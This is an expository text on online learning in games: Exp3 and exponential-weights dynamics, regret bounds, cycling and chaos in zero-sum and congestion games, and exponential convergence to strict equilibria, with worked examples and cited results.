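When both players use Exp3 in a zero-sum game, the gap of their expected average strategies shrinks like $\sqrt{K/T}$, up to logarithms. According to *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a 1999 result of Klein and Young shows that no algorithm can improve this rate for every game, even if the players cooperate. The paper therefore studies which games allow a player to do better. Both players see only their own noisy payoffs, use the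 Tsallis entropy with $q = 1/2$ in place of the ordinary entropy, and rescale all past estimates by a step of $1/(2\sqrt t)$.

The answer depends on the game's equilibrium. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the numbers of actions the two players use in the equilibrium with the most actions. For each action $a$ that player 1 doesn't use, let $\Delta_a$ be the payoff player 1 would lose by switching to it while player 2 stays at equilibrium, and define the gaps of player 2 in the same way. Each player's regret is then at most of order

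$$\sqrt{T(m_1+m_2-2)} + \Big(\sum_a\frac{1}{\Delta_a} + \sum_b\frac{1}{\Delta_b}\Big)\log T.$$

If the game has a unique equilibrium and it is pure, then $m_1 = m_2 = 1$ and only the logarithmic term remains. The regret here is pseudo-regret, so the conclusion about equilibrium applies to strategies averaged over many runs.

In the pure case, the logarithm comes from comparing two expressions for the same quantity. Let $R$ be the sum of the players' regrets against their equilibrium actions. Because the game is zero-sum, $R$ is exactly the sum over rounds of $\Delta_a x_a(t)$, taken over both players' other actions. The general regret bound for this regulariser limits $R$ to a constant $c$ times the sum of $\sqrt{x_a(t)/t}$ over the same actions. Writing $R = 2R - R$ and applying the bound to $2R$ gives

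$$R \le \sum_t\sum_a\Big(2c\sqrt{\frac{x_a(t)}{t}} - \Delta_a x_a(t)\Big) \le \sum_t\sum_a \frac{c^2}{\Delta_a t},$$

because $2c\sqrt{x/t} - \Delta x$ is largest at $\sqrt x = c/(\Delta\sqrt t)$. The sum of $1/t$ over $T$ rounds grows like $\ln T$. The players need not know the gaps or even that the equilibrium is pure. Ito and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with low regret in every game can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, even if it controls both players.

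Regret can also be lower than in the worst case when a game's equilibrium is mixed but nearly pure. Ito and colleagues tested this on a game with two actions per player and equilibrium probabilities $(1-3s,\,3s)$ and $(s,\,1-s)$ for a small number $s$. With $s = T^{-1/3}$, their theory predicts regret of order $T^{1/3}$, and the regret they measured in 512 runs at each horizon grew at close to that rate. They left games with more players and without opposed interests as an open question.

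### Comparing with the value of the game

In a zero-sum game, a player who cannot count on the opponent running the same algorithm can instead measure regret against the value, which is $T$ times the game's value, minus the player's expected total payoff. It never exceeds the player's pseudo-regret, because an equilibrium strategy would earn at least the value in every round. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, distinguish uninformed players, who see only their own payoff, from informed players, who also see the opponent's action.

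Even this benchmark is hard for uninformed players to reach. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) reports a lower bound of order $\sqrt T$ against arbitrary opponents, which it credits to the 2026 paper by Ito and colleagues. The bound holds even within a fixed finite family of games with two actions per player. The same Tsallis algorithm nevertheless keeps regret against the value at order $\log T$ in any game with a strict equilibrium, whatever the opponent does. Each time an opponent departs from such an equilibrium, the player receives extra payoff, which offsets the loss from the confusion the departure causes.

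Informed players can do much better in every zero-sum game. Zhang's algorithm has regret against the value of at most $c(A)\log^2(eT)$, where $c(A)$ depends only on the payoff table $A$. The problem is hard because the opponent decides which columns of the table the player sees. An earlier paper by Maiti and colleagues showed that playing the equilibrium of the estimated table can give regret of order $\sqrt T$, even in a single game with two actions per player. Zhang's player assumes that a cell pays the maximum until the player has observed it enough times, and re-estimates the table from time to time. In between, the player shifts its strategy slightly to exploit columns that the opponent plays too often. The extra payoff from these shifts makes up for the losses from estimation errors.

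Low regret against the value is weaker than low regret against the best fixed action. If the opponent in matching pennies shows Heads in every round, a player who mixes evenly earns the value of 0 on average and has no regret against the value, but always showing Heads would have earned 1 in every round.

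## Why round-by-round play can cycle, diverge or become chaotic

Low regret constrains only averages over rounds, and in many games the strategies in individual rounds never approach an equilibrium. Some of the reasons apply to every rule of this type, and others are specific to exponential weights.

### No uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied smooth continuous-time rules in which each player's change of strategy depends on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. They proved that no such rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if only games with a single equilibrium are considered. Convergence here means that small disturbances around the equilibrium die out at an exponential rate.

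One of their proofs uses three players in a ring, each with two actions. Every player wants to choose a different action from the next player. Player $i$ earns $a_i$ for playing the first action while the next player plays the second, 1 for playing the second while the next player plays the first, and 0 for a match. Player $i$ is indifferent when the next player chooses the first action with probability $a_i/(1+a_i)$. If all the $a_i$ are 1, then in the only equilibrium every player chooses each action with probability $1/2$.

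If we change only player 3's payoffs, to $a_3 = 1.5$, the equilibrium moves to $(0.6, 0.5, 0.5)$, so a rule that finds equilibria must leave player 1 at rest there. Player 1's payoffs haven't changed, and the rule can't use player 3's payoffs to move player 1, so player 1 must also be at rest at $(0.6, 0.5, 0.5)$ in the original game. The same argument works with any nearby probability in place of 0.6. So if only player 1's probability differs slightly from its value at the original equilibrium, player 1's speed is still zero, and the same is true of each other player. The diagonal of the Jacobian matrix at that equilibrium is therefore zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. They can't all have negative real parts, as they would need to for disturbances to die out.

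The replicator equation is uncoupled and has this feature. In matching pennies, if player 2 mixes evenly, player 1's strategy does not change, whatever it is.

The theorem does not rule out all convergence. Hart and Mas-Colell point to uncoupled rules that converge in special families such as two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, and to others that reach correlated equilibria in every game. The 2003 result also covers only rules whose state is the current strategy profile. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. However, that procedure is a search and has little in common with exponential weights.

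### Matching pennies in continuous time

Zero-sum games are among the exceptions, so some uncoupled rule works there. Exponential weights isn't one of them. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two players' probabilities of Heads. The replicator equation gives

$$\dot p = p(1-p)(4q-2), \qquad \dot q = -q(1-q)(4p-2).$$

The natural measure of distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium strategy, $\sum_a x^*_a\ln(x^*_a/x_a)$, which is zero at the equilibrium and infinite when the player drops an action that the equilibrium uses. Summed over both players, it is

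$$D = -\tfrac12\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big) - \tfrac12\ln\big(4q(1-q)\big).$$

Along the path, the first logarithm changes at the rate $(1-2p)(4q-2)$ and the second at the rate $-(1-2q)(4p-2)$. These rates are equal and opposite, so $D$ stays constant. Play moves around the equilibrium on a closed curve. Starting from $p=0.6$ and $q=0.5$, each probability swings between 0.4 and 0.6 forever.

Something similar happens in every two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses all actions, except that with more actions the path need not close. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* proves that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. Each player's total regret still stays bounded, so low regret is not evidence of convergence. If no equilibrium uses all actions, the players gradually stop using those outside the largest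 equilibrium support and keep shifting probability among the rest. Play converges only if the game's equilibrium is unique and pure.

### Discrete rounds drift outwards

Real players take finite steps, and a finite step along the tangent of a closed curve lands slightly outside it. Suppose play starts again from $p=0.6$, $q=0.5$, with full information and $\gamma=0.5$. In round 1, player 1 faces an even mixture, so its payoff vector is $(0,0)$ and $p$ doesn't change. Player 2's payoff vector is $(-0.2, 0.2)$, so the log-odds of Heads fall by $0.5\times0.4=0.2$ and $q$ becomes 0.450. In round 2, player 1's payoff vector is about $(-0.1, 0.1)$, so the log-odds of $p$ fall from 0.405 to 0.306 and $p$ becomes 0.576. Later rounds are computed in the same way.

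| Round | $p$ | $q$ | Exploitability gap | Divergence $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.30 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.576 | 0.401 | 0.35 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.365 | 0.32 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.460 | 0.353 | 0.37 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.388 | 0.372 | 0.48 | 0.060 |
| 7 | 0.329 | 0.425 | 0.49 | 0.073 |
| 8 | 0.297 | 0.510 | 0.43 | 0.090 |

After half a turn, player 1's probability is twice as far from one half as at the start. This distance fluctuates on the way, but $D$ rises in every round.

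It has to rise. Up to a constant, the divergence is a function of the scores,

$$F(Y) = \sum_i\Big(\ln\sum_a e^{Y_{ia}} - \sum_a x^*_{ia}Y_{ia}\Big),$$

whose gradient with respect to player $i$'s scores is $x_i - x^*_i$. A round of play adds $\gamma v_i(x)$ to those scores. To first order, $F$ therefore changes by $\gamma$ times

$$\sum_i\sum_a (x_{ia}-x^*_{ia})\,v_{ia}(x) = \sum_i u_i(x) - \sum_i u_i(x^*_i;x_{-i}).$$

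The first sum is zero because the game is zero-sum. The second is zero because the equilibrium uses all actions, so an equilibrium player gets the value of the game whatever the opponent does. Each step is therefore tangent to the surface on which $F$ is constant. Since $F$ is convex, it never falls below its tangent plane, so the step cannot decrease $F$. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that play moves away from such equilibria towards the boundary, where some action's probability is close to zero. Their result also covers players with different step sizes, some decreasing step sizes, and networks of zero-sum games.

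Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, $D$ grows by a factor of about $1+\gamma^2$ per round. The step size that minimises the regret bound for this game satisfies $\gamma^2T = 2\ln 2$, so over the planned $T$ rounds $D$ grows about fourfold and the distance from equilibrium doubles, however large $T$ is. For 10,000 rounds the step size is 0.012, and the players circle the equilibrium about 19 times while the range of $p$ widens from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.31–0.69.

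With a larger step or a longer run, play reaches the region where both players are nearly pure most of the time, and the growth slows down. Whenever one player's strategy crosses one half while the other is nearly pure, the nearly pure player's log-odds gain about $2\gamma$, but each lap takes longer than the last. Over many laps, the most extreme log-odds grow like $\gamma\sqrt{8T}$. With $\gamma=0.5$, they reach about 140 after 10,000 rounds, which gives the less likely side a probability of around $10^{-61}$. By then a lap takes more than 500 rounds.

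### Sampled actions make play a random process

Under pure-payoff feedback with a constant step, the next strategies depend only on the current ones and the actions drawn, so play is a Markov chain. In matching pennies, each player's log-odds move up or down by $2\gamma$ every round. Players who start at the equilibrium therefore leave it in the first round, whereas with full information they would stay there.

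The convexity argument also applies to any unbiased signal, including importance-weighted estimates without exploration. The average step is the full-information step, and the average of $F$ after a random step is at least its value after the average step, so the expected divergence still rises. Near the equilibrium, it rises much faster than under full information, by about $\gamma^2$ per round instead of $\gamma^2D$. With the step of 0.012, the log-odds have a standard deviation of about 0.74 after 1,000 rounds, which corresponds to a probability of 0.68. Full information takes nearly 10,000 rounds to reach that probability from a starting point of 0.6.

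*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) considers games with a fully mixed equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers. For any region of strategies that stays away from the boundary, it shows that the expected time for play to return after leaving is infinite, and that the share of rounds spent there tends to zero. With two players, it also proves that both spend almost all their time playing nearly pure strategies. Regret stays low because the players keep switching strategies.

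D'Andrea and colleagues ask what play in a general game can converge to. Suppose player $i$ still mixes two actions in the limit, and the others keep drawing some combination of actions against which one of the two pays $d$ more. Each time they draw it, player $i$'s odds between the two actions change by a factor of $e^{\gamma d}$. This happens infinitely often, so the odds can't settle. Play can therefore converge only to equilibria in which all the actions a player mixes pay the same against every combination the others might draw, not only on average. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium, and the mixed equilibrium of the café game isn't one either. If all payoffs in a game differ, only strict equilibria remain.

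Having an equilibrium of this type doesn't guarantee convergence. In the game where player 1 always gets 1 and player 2 wants to match player 1's choice, suppose player 1 starts from an even mixture. The mixture stays even because both actions give player 1 the same payoff. Player 2's log-odds go up or down by $\gamma$ with equal probability in every round, and this random walk has no limit.

D'Andrea and colleagues prove that the probability of playing some strict equilibrium in the next round converges to either 0 or 1. The limit can depend on chance. In one of their games with a single strict equilibrium, play settles on it permanently in some runs and abandons it permanently in others.

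### Noise favours pure strategies in every game

Sampling is only one source of noise. Travel times vary and sensors err. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, model all of this together by adding continuous random shocks to the scores in continuous time:

$$dY_i = v_i(X)\,dt + dM_i, \qquad X_i = \Lambda_i(Y_i),$$

where $M_i$ is a noise term with mean zero. The results cover exponential weights and a range of other regularisers. In any game and at any noise level, every player comes as close as one likes to a pure strategy in finite time, and does so again and again, though not always near the same one. The logit map makes this plausible. Random shocks spread the score differences over an ever wider range, and most of that range corresponds to strategies close to pure.

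Under exponential weights, the expected time to bring one action's probability within $\eta$ of 1 is finite, but the upper bound on it grows exponentially in $(K-1)^2/\eta^2$. The bound may be very loose, but the theorem alone isn't enough to predict how a run of ordinary length will behave.

In this model, play can converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium, so it never converges in a game without one. The stable limits are exactly the strict equilibria. In zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, the expected divergence tends to infinity. Play leaves any region away from the boundary in finite expected time, but its expected return time is infinite. Individual paths needn't tend to the boundary, however. Cauvin and colleagues compare them to Brownian motion, which keeps coming back although its average return time is infinite.

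This appears to conflict with D'Andrea and colleagues' finding that play can converge to a partly mixed profile. In their example, both players get 0 everywhere except in one cell, where both get −1. Once player 1 has almost stopped using the row containing that cell, player 2's two actions give the same payoff in nearly every round, so player 2's scores and mixed strategy stop changing. The 2025 model assumes that the noise in the scores never vanishes, so player 2's scores keep changing and the mixture cannot settle. Under pure-payoff feedback without observation errors, the noise disappears when the others play pure strategies. Which result applies depends on whether a player's payoff observations stay noisy when nobody else is randomising.

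The effect of noise also depends on whether it acts on the scores or on the strategies. In an older model where players imitate each other and the noise acts on the strategies, enough noise makes every pure profile stable, including profiles that are not equilibria.

### Rock, paper, scissors with bandit feedback

O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, ran two copies of Exp3 against each other at rock, paper, scissors for 1,000 rounds, averaging over 100 random seeds. They added Gaussian noise with variance 1 to payoffs of −1, 0 and 1. In round $t$, with $K$ actions, the exploration factor was $\sqrt{K\ln K/t}$, capped at 1, and the step size was $\sqrt{2\ln K/(Kt)}$, which multiplied the whole sum of payoff estimates.

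The divergence from equilibrium rose and then levelled off, and the two players oscillated around the equilibrium together. Two other algorithms, which build an optimistic estimate of the payoff table and play its equilibrium, approached the true equilibrium fairly quickly. Unlike Exp3, they also use the opponent's action, so the comparison shows the value of that information as much as any weakness of exponential weights.

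By a rough calculation, the distance may have levelled off because a step proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ shrinks just fast enough to keep the noise at a constant size, while the opponent's learning rotates play without pulling it back to the centre. Near an even mixture, the difference between two actions' estimates has a mean square of about 10 per round, so after $t$ rounds the difference between their totals has a variance of about $10t$. The squared step is $0.73/t$, so the log-odds have a variance of about 7.3 at every $t$. Their standard deviation is therefore about 2.7, which corresponds to odds of about 15 to 1 in either direction.

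Exp3 did converge, though slowly, against an opponent who best-responded to its current strategy in every round. Such an opponent immediately punishes any action the player uses too often, whereas another learner does so only after a delay, when the player may already have switched to other actions.

### Chaos when the step is too large

A large constant step can also prevent convergence in potential games, even though these games have pure equilibria and no conflict between players to drive a rotation. According to D'Andrea and colleagues, Palaiopanos and co-authors showed in 2017 that exponential weights with full information and a constant step can cycle or become chaotic in congestion games.

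A small example shows the mechanism. Two drivers choose between two roads. The first takes 30 minutes per car using it, so 30 alone and 60 when shared, and the second takes 20 minutes per car. The payoffs are the negative travel times. If both drivers start with the same strategy and take the first road with probability $p$, the first road's payoff exceeds the second's by $50(0.2-p)$. The log-odds $z$ of the first road then follow

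$$z(t+1) = z(t) + 50\gamma\,\big(0.2 - p(t)\big).$$

At $p=0.2$ both roads are equally good. With a small step, $p$ moves smoothly towards this value. Once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.25, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, so play moves away from the mixed equilibrium even along this line. With $\gamma=0.5$, two nearly identical starting points give the following values of $p$.

| Round | Start at 0.30 | Start at 0.31 |
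|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 0.0019 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.075 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.010 |

By round 9 the two runs no longer resemble each other. A one-dimensional map is chaotic in the mathematical sense if, from some starting point, its value rises twice and then falls to or below where it began. Li and Yorke proved that such a map has cycles of every length, along with uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come together and separate. The map here meets this condition, since the values after $z=-9$ are −4.0, 0.55 and −10.3.

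The chaos in this example depends on the drivers being identical. If one driver's log-odds are higher, the difference grows every round, and the drivers end up on separate roads, which is a strict equilibrium. Identical drivers are plausible, though, because a program that starts everyone with scores of zero and uses full information keeps them identical.

The step of 0.5 looks harmless only because the payoffs are in minutes. Travel times run from 20 to 60 minutes, so with payoffs scaled to a range of 1 it corresponds to a step of 20, about 850 times the regret-tuned value for a run of 10,000 rounds. Unscaled payoffs make this mistake easy. For potential games, *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the potential never falls from one round to the next if the step is at most $1/L$, where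 $L$ limits how fast the gradient of the potential can change. In the example $L=20$, so any step up to 0.05 meets this condition. The paper also shows that convergence can still take exponentially many rounds.

### Splitting a game into a converging and a cycling part

Potential games and matching pennies are the two ends of a scale. Candogan and co-authors had shown that every finite game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game, and Legacci and colleagues connected this split to the behaviour of exponential weights. A game is harmonic if, at every joint action, the gains from all possible single-player deviations add up to zero:

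$$\sum_i\sum_b\big(u_i(b;\alpha_{-i}) - u_i(\alpha)\big) = 0.$$

At (Heads, Heads) in matching pennies, player 1 would lose 2 by switching and player 2 would gain 2. In every other cell, too, one player would lose 2 by switching and the other would gain 2.

In continuous time, exponential weights increases the potential in a potential game. In a harmonic game, it preserves volume, measured in a geometry that stretches distances near the boundary. A set of starting points therefore keeps its volume as it moves and can't shrink to a single equilibrium. Legacci and colleagues prove that harmonic games also have a conserved quantity, like $D$ in matching pennies, and that their paths are Poincaré recurrent. Harmonic games need not be zero-sum and can have more than two players, so cycling isn't limited to two-player zero-sum games.

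For two players with two actions each, the split into potential and harmonic parts can be computed quickly by hand. As in the first section, the players take turns switching actions around the four cells, and we add up the switching player's gain at each step. The total is zero in a potential game. In any other game, the harmonic part of each gain is a quarter of the total, and the rest of the gain is the potential part.

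Suppose player 1 gains 3 by matching and player 2 gains 1 by mismatching. The four gains around the cycle are 1, 3, 1 and 3, which total 8, so the harmonic part is matching pennies with a gain of 2 per switch. The potential part is a game in which both players gain 1 by matching. If player 2 instead gains 1 by matching, the four gains are −1, 3, −1 and 3, so the harmonic part has a gain of 1 per switch, and both players gain 2 by matching in the potential part.

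The players cycle in the first game and converge to a matching pair from almost every start in the second. In this family, the larger part determines the behaviour. The first game cycles despite its potential part because it is matching pennies with player 1's payoffs multiplied by 1.5 and player 2's halved, and the sum $D_1/3 + D_2$ of the players' separate divergences is conserved. It counts as harmonic under the wider definition used by Cauvin and colleagues, which allows a weight for each player. The sizes of the two parts therefore indicate the likely behaviour but don't guarantee it, at least when the players' payoffs are on different scales.

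### What the logs show and what a different step changes

Regret and average strategies can look good in all of these cases, so a log should also include the current strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is useful to compare the exploitability gap of the current strategies with that of the averages. It also helps to record the smallest probability of any action on a logarithmic scale. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* shows that, with small enough steps in zero-sum games that have a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, at least two probabilities keep rising above a fixed level and falling below any threshold, however low.

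| Log | Likely cause | Effect of a smaller constant step |
|---|---|---|
| The averages' gap falls while the current gap repeats the same pattern | Rotation | Longer laps at the same distance |
| Each lap is wider and longer than the last, and the smallest probability drops by orders of magnitude | Finite steps in a zero-sum game | Near equilibrium, the distance grows by a factor of about $e^{\pi\gamma}$ per lap, so by less but never inwards |
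| Long nearly pure stretches, switching at different times for each seed | Sampled payoffs | Delay, in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$ |
| Large swings between consecutive rounds, and tiny changes in the start matter within ten rounds | Step too large for the payoff scale | Cures the swings in potential games, leaves the rotation in zero-sum games |

A shrinking step can make cycling hard to see. If the program weights each payoff on arrival with $\gamma_t=1/t$, the divergence in matching pennies grows by a factor of at most 3.7 in total, but the players turn by only $\ln T$ radians in $T$ rounds. After a million rounds they have completed just over two laps. A plot of the last 10,000 rounds is practically flat and easy to mistake for convergence, even though the players may be further from equilibrium than they were at the start. The current gap shows that they have not converged, because it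 is flat at a positive value. With $\gamma_t = 1/\sqrt t$, the divergence near equilibrium grows in proportion to $t$.

Rescaling the whole sum has a different effect because each reduction of the step also shrinks the score differences, which pulls the players towards an even mixture. In matching pennies, where the even mixture is the equilibrium, this pull exceeds the outward drift under full information with $\gamma_t=c/\sqrt t$ and $c<1$, so play near the equilibrium spirals slowly inwards. With sampled payoffs, a smaller $c$ only lowers the level at which the distance from equilibrium settles, and it weakens the regret bound. Reliable convergence to a mixed equilibrium requires changing the algorithm itself.

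## Convergence to a strict equilibrium from nearby starting points

Noise and finite steps push players away from a mixed equilibrium and towards pure strategies. A strict equilibrium can hold them there, because each player loses a definite amount by deviating alone, and small changes in the others' strategies don't wipe out that loss. In *The convergence rate of regularized learning in games*, Giannou and colleagues prove a theorem that also gives the speed. Take a strict equilibrium $x^*$ and a tolerable probability of failure $\delta$. From any starting scores in a certain open set, play converges to $x^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the runs that converge, exponential weights satisfies

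$$\sum_a |x_{ia}(t+1)-x^*_{ia}| \;\le\; C\,e^{-c\,(\gamma_1+\dots+\gamma_t)}$$

for every player $i$, with positive constants $C$ and $c$. If the step is constant, the bound shrinks by the same factor in every round. The theorem covers all three kinds of feedback.

### From a payoff margin to an exponential rate

Fix a player, drop its index, and let $a^*$ be its equilibrium action. At the equilibrium, $a^*$ pays more than any other action $a$. Payoffs depend continuously on the others' strategies, so a slightly smaller margin $c$ survives in a whole neighbourhood:

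$$v_{a^*}(x) - v_a(x) \ge c \quad\text{for all } x \text{ near } x^* \text{ and all } a\ne a^*.$$

In the coordination game, if the other friend goes to café A with probability $q$, the advantage of A over B is $1.6q-0.6$. The advantage is 1 when both friends always go to A, and at least 0.5 whenever $q \ge 0.6875$.

The proof follows the lead of $a^*$ over a wrong action in the scores, $L_a = Y_{a^*}-Y_a$. Each round adds the step size times the difference between two entries of the payoff signal, so

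$$L_a(t+1) = L_a(1) + \sum_{s\le t}\gamma_s\big(\text{drift}_s + \text{noise}_s + \text{bias}_s\big).$$

The drift is the true payoff difference, which is at least $c$ near the equilibrium. The other two terms are the random and systematic errors in the payoff signal.

The margin holds only while all players stay near the equilibrium, and they stay near it only while their leads are large. The proof therefore uses induction on rounds. Suppose every lead starts above $M$ by some reserve, where $M$ is a lead large enough to guarantee the margin. As long as the cumulative noise and bias stay smaller than the reserve plus the accumulated drift, every lead stays above $M$, so the margin also holds in the next round. Under full information there is no noise or bias, so every lead grows in every round and convergence is certain.

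With noisy signals, convergence requires the accumulated noise to stay small in all rounds at once. This noise is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. Doob's maximal inequality bounds the probability that it exceeds a given level at any time up to round $t$. With a constant step, the accumulated noise typically grows like $\sqrt t$, while the drift grows like $t$. Giannou and colleagues let the level grow with $t$, but more slowly than the drift, and show that the probabilities of exceeding it add up to at most $\delta$ over all rounds. The reserve has to cover only the early rounds, before the drift overtakes this level.

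Under the logit map, the odds of a wrong action $a$ against $a^*$ are $e^{-L_a}$, so the probability of $a$ is at most $e^{-L_a}$. Since $L_a$ grows at least in proportion to the sum of the step sizes, this probability decays at least exponentially in that sum.

Giannou and colleagues show that this form of the rate can't be improved in general, using a single player whose two actions pay 1 and 0. The margin is 1 everywhere, so with a step of 0.1 and equal starting scores, the odds of the worse action after $t$ rounds are exactly $e^{-0.1t}$. Its probability falls to one in a million after about 138 rounds. Two friends who start with even odds and have full information need about 163 rounds to bring the probability of choosing the café other than A that low, because A's advantage is only 0.2 at first.

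For pure payoffs and a constant step $\gamma$, Hoeffding's lemma gives an explicit bound on the failure probability. While the margin is at least $c$, a lead $L$ changes by at most $\gamma$ per round and rises by at least $c\gamma$ on average, so $e^{-2cL/\gamma}$ does not increase in expectation. The probability that a lead ever falls by $m$ while the margin holds is therefore at most $e^{-2cm/\gamma}$. Suppose both friends start at A with probability 0.85. Their leads are then 0.95 above the level that guarantees a margin of 0.5, so with a step of 0.1 the chance that either lead ever falls to this level is below 0.02%. With a step of 0.5, the bound is 30%.

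### What the feedback changes

Unlike the regret bounds, the exponential rate has the same form under all three kinds of feedback, because the drift comes from the payoff margin, which doesn't depend on how players estimate their payoffs. Noise affects only the constants, how large the starting lead must be, and which schedules the proof allows.

With full information, exponential weights converges even with very large steps when it starts close to a strict equilibrium, because every round increases the lead of the equilibrium actions' scores over the others. The step of 0.5 that produced chaos for two identical drivers leads to convergence if one driver starts with probability 0.9 on the first road and the other with probability 0.9 on the second. Each driver already prefers their own road, and that road's lead grows by at least 2.5 in the first round.

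Under bandit feedback, a single coincidence can erase a lead built over many rounds. Suppose both friends use a step of 0.1 and an exploration factor of 0.01, and have a lead of 10 for café A after 100 rounds. In each round, both explore café B with probability $0.005^2$, or one in 40,000. If they do, each estimates B's payoff as $0.6/0.005 = 120$ and raises B's score by 12. The odds swing to about 7 to 1 in favour of B, and they will probably settle there. After 1,000 rounds their lead would be about 100, and the same coincidence would barely change their play. A larger starting lead makes failure less likely but not impossible.

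Exploration can also reverse the drift. If both friends' scores strongly favour café B, each still goes to A with probability $\varepsilon/2$. A has the higher expected payoff when the other friend goes there with probability above 0.375, so with $\varepsilon$ above 0.75 the friends learn to prefer A. To converge to B, players who start with heavy exploration need an initial lead in B's score that lasts until $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the drift to favour B.

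### Which schedules work

For pure payoffs, Giannou and colleagues allow steps proportional to $1/n^p$ in round $n$, for any $p$ from 0 to 1. For bandit feedback, they allow the same steps with an exploration factor $\varepsilon$ proportional to $1/n^r$, where $0<r<1/2$. The exploration factor must go to zero so that the bias becomes negligible relative to the drift, but not too fast, because the estimates can be as large as $K/\varepsilon$. With a constant step, the sum of $n$ independent errors of size $n^r$ grows like $n^{r+1/2}$, while the total drift grows like $n$, so the errors stay below the drift only if $r<1/2$.

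This calculation assumes that every error has the largest possible size. A rough calculation using the errors' mean squares, which are only of order $1/\varepsilon$, suggests that any $r$ below 1 would be enough.

All these step sizes multiply payoffs as they arrive. The table gives the number of rounds until the worse action's probability falls to one in a million, for a margin of 1 and equal starting scores.

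| Step in round $t$ | Sum of steps grows like | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1$ | $0.1t$ | 138 |
| $0.1/\sqrt t$ | $0.2\sqrt t$ | 4,900 |
| $0.1/t^{0.6}$ | $0.25\,t^{0.4}$ | 23,500 |
| $0.1/t$ | $0.1\ln t$ | about $10^{60}$ |

A step proportional to $1/t$ is therefore useless in practice, although the theorem covers it.

Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos (2016), in *Exponentially fast convergence to (strict) equilibrium via hedging*, had earlier obtained the same kind of rate for full information with any steps, and for noisy pure payoffs with steps whose squares have a finite sum. The condition on the squares excludes the first two rows of the table. Their proof applies Doob's inequality to the variance of the noise and requires that the noise alone never use up the reserve, without using the drift to offset it. They left bandit feedback for future work.

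Their explicit constants are still useful because they show that the rate depends on the smallest payoff loss from a deviation at the equilibrium, while the numbers of players and actions enter only through the factor $C$. A larger game therefore starts further from equilibrium but halves its distance equally fast. With a smallest loss of 1 and a step of 0.1, this takes about seven rounds. Cohen and colleagues also prove convergence with probability 1 from every starting point when the equilibrium is strict in a global sense, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lack such an equilibrium, and convergence from arbitrary starting points then needs other structure, such as a potential.

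### The sampled strategy converges much more slowly

Under bandit feedback, the exponential rate applies to the logit strategy before exploration is mixed in. The player draws actions from the strategy after mixing, whose distance from the equilibrium can't shrink faster than $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the friends use a step of 0.1 and an exploration factor of $n^{-1/3}$, and play settles at café A. After 1,000 rounds, their logit strategies typically give B a probability below $10^{-30}$, but each friend still goes there 5% of the time because of the exploration. Reducing that to one in a million would take about $10^{17}$ rounds. A user who wants the equilibrium strategy should compute it from the scores without the exploration.

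### Projection finishes in finitely many rounds

The theorem also covers other regularisers, and the choice of regulariser determines how quickly the probability of the other actions falls as the equilibrium action's lead grows. Giannou and colleagues derive a rate for each of several regularisers. The next table applies their formulas to the same single player with a margin of 1 and a constant step of 0.1.

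| Penalty | Worse action's probability at lead $L$ | Rounds to one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (projection) | $(1-L)/2$, and zero from $L=1$ | 10, when it is exactly zero |
| Negative entropy (exponential weights) | $1/(1+e^{L})$ | 138 |
| Tsallis entropy, $q=1/2$ | about $4/(L+2)^2$ | about 20,000 |
| Logarithmic | about $1/L$ | about 10 million |

Projection still reaches the equilibrium in finitely many steps with bandit feedback, apart from the exploration. The Tsallis entropy has the best order of regret under bandit feedback, but here it converges far more slowly than projection, whose regret guarantees are weak. A player who needs low regret has to remain able to switch actions, so it is slow to commit to an equilibrium when nothing is going to change.

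Giannou and colleagues tested the prediction over 2,000 rounds in two games, using constant steps and an exploration factor proportional to $n^{-1/3}$. In the Battle of the Sexes, two partners want to spend an evening together but prefer different concerts. This game has two strict equilibria, and the runs started from random scores between −1 and 1. The other game was a Pigou road network with 1,000 drivers, where one road always has a delay of 1 and the other's delay is the share of drivers using it. Giannou and colleagues report exponential convergence for exponential weights and convergence in finitely many rounds for projection, and they describe the Pigou runs as especially clear evidence for the projection result.

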